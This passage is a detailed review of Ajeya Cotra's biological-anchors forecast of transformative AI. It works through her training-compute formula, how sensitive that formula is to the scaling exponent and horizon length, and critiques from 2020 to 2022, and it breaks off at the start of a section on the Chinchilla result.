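The definition confused some readers after Ajeya Cotra posted the draft on LessWrong. One pointed out that the definition describes H as an amount of data, then measures it in subjective seconds, while the formula uses it as subjective seconds per sample. The units in the Part 3 formula are consistent, because multiplying FLOP per second by seconds per data point and by the number of data points gives FLOP. But to use the formula, a forecaster has to convert data into seconds by asking how long a person would take to process the same material, which the reader called an implicit leap of faith. The conversion is fairly easy for text, because people read at a known speed, but much less clear for data that no person could follow, such as readings from thousands of sensors.

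The same reader wondered why the definition involved small changes to the model, when the formula seemed to require only the amount of experience that makes up one useful example. The reason appears to be that SGD trains a model by making small changes. These changes can improve the model only if the data give some indication of which ones would help, so the definition measures how much experience it takes to get that indication.

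Another reader questioned Cotra's assumption that doubling H would double the total data required. He thought H resembled the best batch size (the number of examples a model should process before each adjustment), which he expected to have a more complicated relationship with total data. The relationship might be logarithmic or exponential, for example, and he suggested that Cotra include uncertainty about its form.

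Cotra agreed that this uncertainty was important. She said it had implicitly led her to give more weight to the short-horizon anchor and to the possibility that training would require more computation than any anchor implied. She still predicted a linear relationship in clean, artificial cases. For example, if researchers inserted a blank frame after every normal frame of an Atari game, she expected the computation needed for training to double.

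That prediction is plausible, but it covers only the simplest case. The blank frames make each game longer without making it any harder to learn. In a real task with a longer horizon, the model also takes more actions before it gets feedback, and a single success or failure reveals little about which actions mattered. The model could then need more attempts as well as longer ones, which would more than double the data requirement. The requirement could also grow by less than a factor of two if the model learned something useful along the way.

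In a separate exchange, two readers who had made their own versions of the forecast disagreed about whether H is a property of the task or of the training method. One thought that even humans have a horizon of about a second, because their brains update constantly, and he was impressed by how much GPT-3 had learned from predicting one token at a time. The other replied that this confused the task with the way a model learns it. He said GPT-3 could do tasks with horizons of up to 2,048 tokens, the most text it could take in at once, and had seen more than 100 million examples of that length in training.

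The first reader pointed out that Cotra's definition refers to the data a model processes in training, which makes H a property of the training run. The second reader agreed, and thought the report had not needed to distinguish the training run from the task because it assumes that a developer trains a model directly on one transformative task. But he argued that a forecast also has to reflect how hard the task is. He said that summarising a document and working as a personal assistant should have different timelines, even if developers start from the same language model for both, and that H was the only term in the formula that could plausibly account for the difference.

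The first reader's interpretation is correct for calculating compute, since the formula multiplies H by the number of data points the model processes. The second reader's concern still matters, because a low average horizon helps only if the resulting model can do the task. Both agreed that a developer might train a model mostly on text prediction and then add a little training on the long task, which would keep the average horizon short. The second reader recalled that this possibility was an important reason he gave weight to short horizons, and he believed the same was true for Cotra.

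The two readers chose fairly similar weights. One gave 50% to short horizons, 20% to medium and 10% to long, while the other gave 30%, 40% and 10%. When they put all the weight on short horizons, the first got a median date of 2031 and the second got 2041, about ten years earlier than his previous median. They had also changed other settings in Cotra's model, so the difference between the two dates does not come from H alone.

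## The full calculation and its sensitivity to the exponent

Cotra's formula multiplies the model's FLOP per subjective second (F) by the horizon length (H) and the number of data points (K × P^α). With her central values and the K from her worked example, a short horizon requires about 2e32 FLOP, roughly 20 times the median she published for that anchor. Most of the gap seems to come from K. How much the answer depends on α is also largely determined by K, since a small change in α has an enormous effect if K stays fixed but a modest one if K changes with it.

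### From the brain to a parameter count

Cotra converted F (1e16) into a parameter count by assuming that a network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and that it runs 0.1 to 10 times per second. She disregarded networks that perform more FLOP per parameter because they usually process only images, which made them less representative of a transformative model.

Cotra based the model's number of runs per second on human speeds. Each synapse in the brain fires about 0.1 to 2 times per second. English speakers say about 2.5 words per second, read about 4 and type slightly more than one, so a model that handles one token per run would need a few runs per second to keep up. Typical human reaction times are about 250 milliseconds, and those of fighter pilots and top video-game players are closer to 100 milliseconds, which corresponds to a range of 4 to 10 runs per second.

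Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and dividing F by each end gives the range for P:

1e16 / 1,000 = 1e13 parameters

1e16 / 0.1 = 1e17 parameters

The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1e15. Cotra chose a lower centre of 3e14, which is F divided by 10^1.5 (about 30), because she expected developers to favour designs with fewer parameters.

She shifted the whole probability distribution for F by the same factor, so in her model a network that performs more computation always has proportionally more parameters. An error in F therefore enters the calculation twice, once through the cost of processing each data point and again through the number of data points. Training compute grows as

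F × F^α = F^(1+α)

which is F^1.8 when α is 0.8. If a transformative model needed ten times as much computation per second as Cotra assumed, training it would take about 63 times as much compute.

Cotra acknowledged that real designs can depart from the fixed ratio. The language model GShard uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each run, while the chess computer Deep Blue did a lot of computation with few learned parameters. For the same F, P could therefore be much larger or smaller than her ratio implies.

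### The central calculation and the published medians

The short-horizon anchor has a median H of about 32 subjective seconds, so each data point costs 32 × 1e16 = 3.2e17 FLOP. The data rule with K = 1,700 requires 6.5e14 data points for 3e14 parameters, and the product is

1e16 × 32 × 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 2e32 FLOP

The table repeats this calculation for the other anchors that use the data rule. Its last column shows the K that would reproduce each of Cotra's medians.

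| Anchor | Median H | Training FLOP with K = 1,700 | Cotra's median | K needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 | 80 |
| Medium horizon | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 | 250 |
| Long horizon | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 | 830 |
| Genome | About 5 years | 4e34 | 3e33 | 140 |

Cotra did not explain the difference in Part 3. Some of it could arise because the median of a product equals the product of the medians only under certain conditions, such as when every distribution is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. But the calculated figure is too high for all four anchors, which again suggests that K is well below 1,700.

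The three neural network medians are also too far apart. The median H rises by a factor of 1,000 from each anchor to the next and the other inputs stay the same, so the training compute should rise by the same factor. Cotra's figures rise by a factor of about 3,000. Epoch AI gives medians of 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37, which rise by a factor of only about 300.

Rounding could explain both sets of figures. If the underlying medians were close to 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37, Cotra rounded the short-horizon figure down and the long-horizon figure up, and Epoch AI did the reverse. K = 1,700 would then give a result about seven times too high for every horizon, and a K of about 250 would fit all three. That is close to the value of about 300 that makes the rule match GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020. If this conjecture is right, the forecast was roughly consistent with GPT-3, and only the worked example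 was inconsistent with it.

The worked example supports the derivation of P. Its model performs 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, and dividing that by 30 gives about 3e9 parameters, the size she assumed. The 1e11 misprinted as the parameter count is therefore probably the value of F.

### The weights

Cotra set the weights partly by subtraction. She thought there was about a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She could see someone defending 75%, but not 50% or less. She put the chance at about 80% for the long-horizon anchor's amount or less.

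| Anchor | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% |

She chose the first four weights directly. The short-horizon anchor got 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute. She considered the medium-horizon anchor the most likely. If learning to learn has a natural horizon of several months, she found it highly plausible that developers could shorten it by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but reaching the short range would take a factor of 100,000 to a million. The long-horizon anchor got what was left of the 80%, and the evolution anchor got what was left of the 90%.

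Epoch AI reverses two of the weights, reporting 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones. The figures in the table come from the end of Part 3, and *disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a forum post whose author adapted Cotra's model, lists the same ones. The mistake moves five percentage points of probability from about 1e31 FLOP to about 1e38, but it has little effect on the middle of the forecast. With the correct weights, the three anchors with the lowest compute estimates have 35% of the probability and the medium-horizon anchor has the next 30%, so the halfway point is near the medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP, ignoring overlap between the anchors. With the reversed weights, it is somewhat higher.

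Before combining the anchors, Cotra also reduced the probability that amounts of compute companies could already afford would be enough. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar with about 1e23 FLOP for roughly $1 million. She reasoned that if a similar amount were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have trained one, or at least a model with a massive economic impact. She set the probability below 1e23 FLOP to zero and reduced it between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with the reduction shrinking to zero at 1e27.

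This adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of the others'. It cannot explain the gap between the calculation and the short-horizon median, because removing low values raises a median and the published median is already below the calculated value. But it does give an idea of how wide the distributions were, since at least a tenth of the short-horizon distribution must have been below 1e27 FLOP, 10,000 times less than its median.

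### Changing the exponent with and without the coefficient

Suppose a forecaster keeps K at 1,700 and raises α by 0.1. The data requirement for Cotra's central model then grows by a factor of

(3e14)^0.1 ≈ 28

Raising α from 0.8 to 1, the value from learning theory, multiplies the requirement by nearly 800. On this calculation the forecast looks almost worthless, because the exponents researchers had measured by 2020 differed by far more than 0.2.

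The calculation is misleading, though, because K and α are not independent. K is the number of data points that the rule gives for a network with one parameter, since 1 raised to any power is 1, and forecasters have no reason to hold that number fixed. The evidence comes from networks with millions or billions of parameters, and changing α while keeping K the same changes the rule's predictions for those networks. With K = 1,700 and α = 1, for example, GPT-3 would have needed about 3e14 tokens, a thousand times as many as OpenAI used.

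A better test requires the rule to give the right amount of data for a model that somebody has trained. If a model with P₀ parameters used D₀ data points, then

K = D₀ / P₀^α

and the rule becomes

data points = D₀ × (P / P₀)^α

The exponent now applies only to the ratio between the two model sizes. Cotra's central model has about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, so each 0.1 added to α multiplies the data by 1,700^0.1, or about 2.1. Raising α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the data by 4.4.

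On a graph with logarithmic axes, the rule is a straight line with slope α. If K is fixed, changing α pivots the line at a network with one parameter, more than 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the size of interest. If the data for GPT-3 is fixed instead, the line pivots at GPT-3, about three orders of magnitude below the size of interest, and a steeper line needs a smaller K, as the table shows.

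| α | Data points with K = 1,700 | Data points if the rule matches GPT-3 | K that matches GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 4e8 | 5e12 | 2e7 |
| 0.74 | 9e13 | 7e13 | 1,400 |
| 0.80 | 6.5e14 | 1.2e14 | 300 |
| 1.00 | 5e17 | 5e14 | 1.7 |
| 1.39 | 2e23 | 9e15 | 0.00007 |

Cotra considered exponents from 0.37 to 1.39. Across that range, the data requirement varies by a factor of about 2,000 if the rule has to match GPT-3, and by more than 14 orders of magnitude if K is fixed.

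The exponent matters more if the reference model is smaller than GPT-3. If the rule has to match the largest model in the OpenAI experiments instead, the factor of 4.4 becomes 11. The exponent also matters more if the transformative model is larger. With GPT-3 as the reference, raising α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the data by 2.3 for a model with 1e13 parameters and by 14 for one with 1e17.

This approach also assumes that GPT-3 received the right amount of data. If OpenAI should have used ten times as much, the data requirement for every other model size also rises tenfold, whatever the exponent α is. For Cotra's central model, this has the same effect as raising α by about 0.3. Forecasters therefore need to know how much data present-day models should have at least as much as they need to know how fast the requirement grows with model size.

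Cotra's own probability distributions may have reflected this. In one reader's reconstruction of her model, the exponent α has a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives a 16% chance that α is 1 or more. The reconstruction also has a distribution for the amount of data that a model with 1 trillion parameters needs, rather than a separate one for K. Its median is about 1.6e11 data points, and its standard deviation is 1.5 orders of magnitude.

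Under that scheme, raising α by one standard deviation triples the data for 3e14 parameters, while raising the data for the trillion-parameter model by one standard deviation multiplies it by 32. The exponent would then have contributed much less to the spread of the forecast than the overall level of the rule. However, the reconstruction only approximates Cotra's notebook. Its central values give about 5e30 FLOP for a short horizon, half of her median for that horizon, and about 5e36 FLOP for a long one, a twentieth of her corresponding median.

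### An estimate of 1e7 to 1e24 data points

A reader made the fixed-coefficient calculation in a 2023 comment on Epoch's blog post *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, which graphed scaling exponents from many studies. The reader took the plausible range for α to be 0.3 to 1.6 and asked what that meant for timelines.

He started from Cotra's median training requirement, which he recalled as 1e35 FLOP. He divided this by 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and by 1e5 subjective seconds per data point to get 1e14 data points, which he thought was consistent with an exponent of 0.8. He estimated that an exponent of 0.3 would roughly halve the number of zeros, giving about 1e7 data points, and that an exponent of 1.6 would give about 1e24. He concluded that the training requirement was uncertain by something like 15 orders of magnitude, but warned that he had done the arithmetic in his head.

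Scaling the number of zeros in proportion to α amounts to holding K fixed at a value close to 1. An exact calculation with K = 1,700 gives an even wider range, from about 4e7 to 2.5e26. But with the same K, an exponent of 0.3 would mean that GPT-3 needed only about 4 million tokens, and an exponent of 1.6 would mean that it needed more than 1e21. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 rules out the lower figure, since nobody could train a useful language model of that size on the text of a few dozen books. The higher figure is billions of times the number of tokens OpenAI used.

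When the rule has to match GPT-3, the range becomes

3e11 × 1,700^0.3 ≈ 3e12 data points

3e11 × 1,700^1.6 ≈ 5e16 data points

These differ by a factor of about 16,000, or roughly four orders of magnitude. That is still a lot of uncertainty for a forecast, but much less than the reader's range, which spans about 17 orders of magnitude.

The post's author did not accept the reader's interpretation either. He replied that the graph was noisy and that he found the theoretical arguments convincing enough to give more than 50% credence to an exponent of 1. He was more concerned about the factor of 1e5 for the horizon length, which he thought would be hard to estimate even if everyone agreed on α.

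### Comparison with horizon length and model size

Training compute is a million times larger at the long-horizon median of H than at the short-horizon median. No exponent in the range Cotra considered changes compute that much if the rule matches GPT-3. Within a single anchor, though, H varies by only three orders of magnitude, which affects compute about as much as changing the exponent from 0.37 to 1.39.

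Model size can matter even more. If F stays at 1e16 and only the number of operations per parameter is uncertain, P ranges from 1e13 to 1e17, which changes the data requirement by a factor of about 1,600. But Cotra was also unsure how large a transformative model would be relative to the brain, and allowed about three orders of magnitude in either direction. Because F and P move together in her model, this changes training compute by more than five orders of magnitude either way.

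The adapted model in *disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* illustrates the effect. Its author's best guess was that a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's computation per second, while Cotra's forecast used ten times the brain's computation. In her formula, that change alone reduces training compute by a factor of about 500. This is a larger effect than that of any change to α discussed so far, except those that leave K fixed or go from one extreme of the measured exponents to the other.

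The exponent also affects how strongly training compute depends on model size. A tenfold increase in F multiplies training compute by about 23 if α = 0.37, by 100 if α = 1, and by about 250 if α = 1.39. An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power therefore changes the result more when data needs grow quickly with model size.

The genome anchor's parameter count does not depend on F, so an error in F enters the calculation only once. The estimate is also less sensitive to α if the rule is set to match models of about the same size as the anchor's, because P/P₀ is then close to 1 and changing the exponent has little effect.

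This second advantage mostly disappears if GPT-3 is the reference point. The genome-sized network has about 230 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, so raising α from 0.8 to 1 cuts its data requirement to about a third. The same change multiplies the brain-sized network's requirement by 4.4. The two effects are similar in size, but a higher exponent would lower the compute estimate for the genome anchor and raise the estimates for the neural network anchors.

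### What a factor of ten means in years

Part 4 of Cotra's report turns training compute into dates using three assumptions. The price of a given amount of computation halves every 2.5 years. The amount developers will spend on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for the same result every 2 to 3.5 years.

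These improvements multiply, so their rates add when expressed as doublings per year. With the fastest algorithmic progress in that range, the total is

1/2.5 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.4 doublings per year

A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings and therefore takes about 2.4 years. With the slowest algorithmic progress, it takes about 2.8 years.

Progress slows once spending on a training run reaches the limit of 1% of GDP. Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run in 2025. If the largest economy grows by 3% a year from about $21 trillion in 2020, spending reaches the limit in the early 2040s and then grows only as fast as the economy. After that, each further factor of ten in required compute adds about 3.5 to 4.6 years. Cotra also expected computing prices to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude, and set a limit on algorithmic progress for each anchor, so a factor of ten adds even more time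 late in the century.

| Change to the calculation | Effect on training compute | Delay before spending reaches its limit | Delay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0.8 to 1, rule matches GPT-3 | 4.4 times | 1.5 to 2 years | 2 to 3 years |
| α from 0.8 to 1, K fixed | 800 times | 7 to 8 years | 10 to 13 years |
| α from 0.37 to 1.39, rule matches GPT-3 | 2,000 times | 8 to 9 years | 12 to 15 years |
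| F ten times higher, with P in proportion | 63 times | 4 to 5 years | 6 to 8 years |
| H from the short median to the long median | 1 million times | 14 to 17 years | 21 to 27 years |

The delays apply to a single neural network anchor. Cotra put the median of the whole forecast at about 2050, and it would move by less when α changes, because the lifetime and evolution anchors do not use the data rule and the genome anchor may move the other way. The longer delays apply to that date because 2050 falls after the spending limit takes effect. The shorter delays apply for someone who puts most weight on short horizons.

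Every error in the formula would shift the forecast by fewer years if effective compute, which combines spending, prices and algorithms, grew faster. *disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years and that computing prices halve every 2.8 years. If spending still doubles every two years, effective compute then grows tenfold in only 2 to 2.3 years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review that uses data from 2020 to 2025, also reports that Cotra underestimated the annual growth in effective compute.

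## Objections to extending language model laws to transformative AI, 2020 to 2022

Every estimate so far assumes that a scaling law fitted to text prediction will hold for a network about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3 that is learning a quite different task. Critics could not test this assumption because nobody in 2020 had such a network or a training task for it. They instead debated what the OpenAI results mean, whether the brain follows similar laws, and whether a forecast depends on those results being correct.

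### How good a transformative model has to be

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, doubted that a roughly brain-sized network, with about 1e15 parameters, would need about 1e15 data points to be useful for transformative work. As he read them, the scaling laws show how to get the lowest loss from a given compute budget, but not how low the loss must be for such work. Perhaps 1e13 parameters and 1e13 data points would be enough. Because training compute grows with the product of the two, that network would need 10,000 times less compute.

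His evidence came from GPT-3. Extrapolating its performance at text prediction suggested that a model would need about 1e15 parameters and 1e15 data points to match people, but its scores on other language tasks seemed likely to reach useful levels much sooner. He gave a 25% chance that, if a model trained only to predict text scored high on all those tasks, its scores would be due to general intelligence of the relevant kind.

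Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the chance at 10% to 20%. He thought the tasks were easy and that even superhuman scores on them would not transform the world. Calculators, for example, already beat people at arithmetic. He and Cotra both expected AI to become extremely useful well before it became transformative. Cotra had pointed to programs that were already slightly useful for routine coding, including a Microsoft model with about 370 million parameters trained on 1.2 billion lines of code. Useful small models are therefore compatible with her forecast, but they do not show how large a transformative model must be.

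Another participant in the discussion pointed out that OpenAI's joint equation does relate data to a level of performance. With the constants that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, it is

loss = [(6.4e13 / N)^0.74 + 1.8e13 / D]^0.103

The first term depends only on the number of parameters N and the second only on the number of tokens D. When one term is much larger than the other, it almost entirely determines the loss. At 1e12 tokens, for example, increasing the number of parameters from 1e12 to 1e15 lowers the predicted loss only from 1.46 to 1.35.

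The table applies the equation to Cotra's central model of 3e14 parameters. The top row uses the amount of data her rule requires, and the last column gives the size of a network that would do equally well with unlimited data.

| Data points | Predicted loss | Equivalent network with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5e14 | 0.90 | 2.7e14 parameters |
| 6.5e13 | 0.95 | 1.3e14 parameters |
| 6.5e12 | 1.12 | 1.4e13 parameters |
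| 6.5e11 | 1.41 | 7e11 parameters |
| 1e11 | 1.71 | 6e10 parameters |

The lowest predicted losses are not believable, because the equation sets no minimum loss. But the pattern explains the assumption behind the data rule. With a hundredth of the data, the brain-sized network performs no better than one with about a twentieth of its parameters. A developer has a good reason to build the larger network only if the task demands performance that no smaller network could reach.

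The participant found it odd that Cotra starts with the model's size and then uses the scaling relation to infer how good the model must be. One would expect a forecaster to start with what a transformative model has to do, and then work out the size and data it needs.

This explanation removed most of Kokotajlo's worries. He reasoned that the brain probably does some important things that a much smaller network could not do as well, and that if transformative AI requires one of them, it also requires a matching amount of data. This defence of the method is coherent, but it assumes that transformative AI does require one of these things. That assumption comes from a judgement about the brain and the economy, and nothing in the language model experiments supports it. In a separate discussion, another reader noted that even for language, researchers did not know how loss relates to practical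 ability and had no very good way to measure that ability.

### What counts as a data point

Kokotajlo had concluded from the equation that the number of data points should roughly equal the number of parameters. The participant who had explained the equation to him replied that this ratio depends on what counts as a data point. Kaplan and colleagues counted each token as one. They could equally well have counted everything the model processes in one pass, about 1,000 tokens, as a single data point, and the same results would then have implied about 1e12 data points for 1e15 parameters. Two systems can share a scaling exponent and still need very different amounts of data.

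In Cotra's notation, changing what counts as one data point changes the coefficient K but not the exponent α. For a single task, the compute estimate stays the same. If each data point contains 1,000 times as many tokens, H rises by a factor of 1,000 and K falls by the same factor.

The problem arises when a forecaster moves from one task to another. The median H is about a million times larger in Cotra's long-horizon anchor than in her short-horizon anchor, but K has the same distribution in both. This in effect assumes that a model needs as many year-long attempts at a hard job as half-minute attempts at an easy one. The earlier debate over H showed that a model might need either more or fewer attempts when each one is longer, and experiments on text prediction cannot settle which.

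This is probably the most serious gap in the extrapolation. Matching the rule to GPT-3 reduces an error in α but not this gap, because GPT-3's data provides no information about how many attempts a different kind of task requires.

### Whether the brain lies on the curve

Estimating a network's size from the brain and its training data from OpenAI's results makes most sense if evolution faced a similar trade-off between brain size and experience. Shah presumed that it had, since evolution would also have favoured good performance for little computation. Kokotajlo disagreed because a larger model and longer training both use more computation, whereas a larger brain and a longer childhood have different disadvantages for an animal. A larger brain needs more energy, while a longer childhood gives the animal more chances to die before reproducing and slows population growth. Evolution might therefore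 have favoured a large brain with little experience, even if a smaller brain with ten times the experience would have been more capable.

Shah replied that comparisons between evolved and engineered designs always have this problem. Birds did not evolve solely for a high ratio of power to weight either, but forecasters can still learn something by comparing them with engines on that measure. Cotra had based her factor of ten for less efficient human designs on such comparisons. Shah thought a critic who rejects the comparison for brains should name a specific pressure that worked against efficient use of computation.

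Kokotajlo's point about childhood seems to meet that demand. His objection concerns the balance between size and experience, so a factor of ten for design quality does not address it.

The size of the possible error depends on how much data a person receives. Kokotajlo suggested about 100 data points a second, or 1e11 over a billion seconds of life. If the brain followed OpenAI's equation and each data point counted as a token, the last row of the table would apply. A network with about 5,000 times fewer parameters could match the brain, and the predicted loss would be slightly worse than the equation gives for GPT-3. If that is absurd, brains must learn by different rules, perhaps because the genome supplies knowledge that a network must get from data. In that case, the brain's size is a less reliable guide to the size of a network that follows OpenAI's equation.

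Kokotajlo later found an estimate that the senses deliver about 1e7 bits a second, or 1e16 over the same period, which would put the brain close to the curve. He wondered whether people seem to learn from few examples only because they draw on so much earlier experience. But a bit from the retina is not obviously equivalent to a word of text, and the two counts differ by a factor of 100,000. Nobody can use the human lifetime to confirm or refute the data rule without first justifying one of these counts.

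David Roodman (2021), in *Comments on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, wanted a single framework that includes both evolution and individual learning. In his version, training happens at two levels. At the lower level, a network adjusts its parameters during one long run, as an animal learns while growing up. At the upper level, researchers or evolution adjust the much smaller set of choices that govern the run, and each full run informs only one adjustment.

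Cotra's long-horizon anchor combines lifelong data points with a count based on all 3e14 parameters. In a two-level scheme, the number of lifelong data points would instead depend on the much smaller number of upper-level choices. Another reader, who also compared the brain to a system that learns continuously, guessed that researchers would need only 10 to 100 full runs. At the lifetime anchor's 1e28 FLOP per run, that is 1e29 to 1e30 FLOP, less than Cotra's short-horizon median. But the guess assumes a network that can learn from one lifetime of experience, which the networks of 2020 were far from able to do.

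Roodman also objected to averaging anchors that contradict one another. If the anchors are uncertain measurements of the same quantity, standard Bayesian practice is to multiply their probability distributions. Two equally wide bell curves centred on 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP would combine into a narrower one centred on about 3e34. Several readers replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what training will require, and at most one of them can describe the first transformative model. They were right about the arithmetic, because rival hypotheses should be averaged. Roodman also made a broader suggestion, to look for the least implausible way of reconciling the anchors, which does not depend on multiplying their distributions.

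### New data and new architectures

In 2022, after new experiments had corrected the exponent, one reader called the GPT-3 scaling law a very shaky best guess for a transformative model. He argued that scaling would change when developers trained on other kinds of data, and again when they adopted a different architecture. He saw human brains as existing evidence that another learning system could scale quite differently. He thought forecasters should treat the biological anchors as a loose starting point and give more weight to the current state and pace of AI research.

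In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Shah had defended the laws as precise and reasonably robust, and as a more principled basis than the length of a human life. But their precision on one kind of task is weak evidence that they hold for another. The Baidu and OpenAI experiments both included language modelling, yet they had already produced exponents on either side of 1. Cotra acknowledged this by using wide distributions, but their width doesn't guarantee that they include the right value.

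Kokotajlo raised a more optimistic version of the same concern. People who knew more about machine learning than he did had told him that existing techniques could make training far more data-efficient than it was for GPT-3, with some techniques giving an improvement of about 100 times. Shah asked why nobody had done this, since a thousandfold improvement would let anyone with about $1,000 match GPT-3's performance. He offered to bet at ten to one that this would not happen within a year. Cotra's model also allows for better algorithms, with a hundredfold improvement by about 2037.

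Shah would not bet against a hundredfold improvement in the efficiency of systems like GPT-3 by 2030, partly because researchers were working directly on them. He expected slower progress on a transformative task because nobody was yet optimizing for one. If he was right, efficiency gains measured on language models would not automatically transfer to transformative tasks.

In an April 2022 review that won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, Jennifer Lin gave reasons to doubt that the architectures of the time would scale to general intelligence at all. If they cannot, no amount of data would be enough to train them for a transformative task, so the data rule has no correct exponent for such a task.

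One argument Lin criticized relied on the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough feedforward network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. The theorem guarantees that suitable parameter values exist, but not that training will find them, and it does not specify how much data that would take. Lin also suggested that theories of how simple networks learn might one day show which abilities an architecture cannot acquire. When a commenter objected that recurrent networks differ from the simple ones she had discussed, she agreed and said she had not claimed to prove that they could not scale.

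Another reader thought Lin and Cotra disagreed because their intuitions differed. He took Lin to give about a 50% chance that the brain relies on some special architecture which researchers could not find even by imitating evolution, and Cotra about 10%. He considered 5% generous, given the history of AI. If there were a 50% chance that none of the anchors would be enough, the forecast probability of transformative AI could never rise above 50%, so Cotra's method would give no median date, or at best an extremely distant one.

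### Yudkowsky's rejection of biological estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a long attack on the whole approach in December 2021. He nevertheless expected AI sooner than Cotra did, according to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Yudkowsky argued that engineers and evolution use resources so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. For example, the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive. He compared Cotra to Hans Moravec, the roboticist who in 1988 used the brain's computing power to forecast human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. In Yudkowsky's view, neither Moravec nor Cotra knew what result a given amount of computation would produce.

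The argument applies directly to the data rule. Yudkowsky expected the report's numbers of parameters and training examples to be wildly wrong for whatever method first succeeded, which might not even be mainly a neural network. He also suspected that just enlarging GPT-3 to the size of a brain would fail, and that performance would level off at around what he imagined for GPT-4. Later language models went well beyond GPT-4, but their developers also changed the training methods, so their success does not test that claim.

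Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered that computation is more relevant than power consumption because AI performance had improved systematically with computation, and systems had begun to show insect-like abilities at roughly the computing power of insects. He said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if the same were true of watts. This is a good reason to consider compute, but it does not establish how much data a brain-sized network needs.

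### What Karnofsky's bounds require

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky's main defence was that the report limits the range of plausible dates without trying to identify the most likely one. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He thought it unlikely that anyone would develop transformative AI by blind trial and error on long tasks. He also conceded that developers might find it prohibitively hard to give a model enough attempts at the key tasks, even with all the computing power they needed. But if trial and error would work, the computing power it needs is a soft upper limit on the amount required, because somebody may first find a method that needs less.

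Karnofsky drew three conclusions about dates, which depend on the data rule to different degrees.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible | Role of the data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Supports the claim that long-horizon training would still cost too much |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% | Determines which very large training runs would be sufficient |
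| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% | Small, because the evolution anchor also becomes affordable |

For 2060, he relied on training runs for models that perform ten times the brain's computation, on tasks that require enormous computation for even one attempt. The data rule still determines how many attempts the model needs. If transformative tasks need many more attempts than text prediction suggests, those runs will fail. A more efficient method might reduce the compute required, but that possibility doesn't rule out an error in the data rule that could make the true requirement higher than the estimate.

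The forecast date is less sensitive to the scaling rule than the compute estimate is, because affordable compute grows exponentially. Replacing the rule's exponent of 0.8 with Baidu's 1.39, while keeping the rule matched to GPT-3, multiplies the data requirement by about 80. At the rates of progress Cotra expected after spending reaches its limit, this adds roughly 7 to 9 years. Karnofsky also relied on four decades of better algorithms, more investment and more data from commercial use, which do not depend on the rule.

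The evolution anchor gives much better protection because it contains neither α nor K. At 1e41 FLOP, it is 1,000 times the long-horizon median, and it would still be higher if the long-horizon estimate used an exponent of 1.39. One reader objected that such a large number was irrelevant to timelines, but Karnofsky replied that even this anchor implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. The anchor's weakness, which Lin identified, is that repeating evolution's computation helps only if researchers know what kinds of designs to search through and how to test them.

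The 2036 claim depends on the data rule holding in the opposite direction. Karnofsky thought that if long-horizon tasks proved important, there would hardly be enough compute to train on them by 2036. Kokotajlo's smaller network, or a model that learned mostly from short tasks, would undermine this argument. Progress on short language tasks could not show whether long-term planning would follow quickly or take decades, because people on both sides predicted that progress.

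Cotra treated her forecast as a rough central estimate rather than purely as an upper limit. She saw reasons the date might be too late, such as the possibility of more efficient methods, and reasons it might be too early. For a central estimate, the data rule has to be about right, because an error in either direction matters.

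## The 2022 Chinchilla result and the revised exponent

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind reported that a developer with a growing compute budget should increase training data in proportion to model size. This implies a scaling exponent α of 1, whereas Cotra had used 0.8. They also found that the largest language models of the time had been trained on far too little data. Both findings increase the compute that Cotra's formula gives for a brain-sized network, even though they showed developers how to get a better model from the same budget.

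### Four hundred training runs

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, and developers largely did so. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

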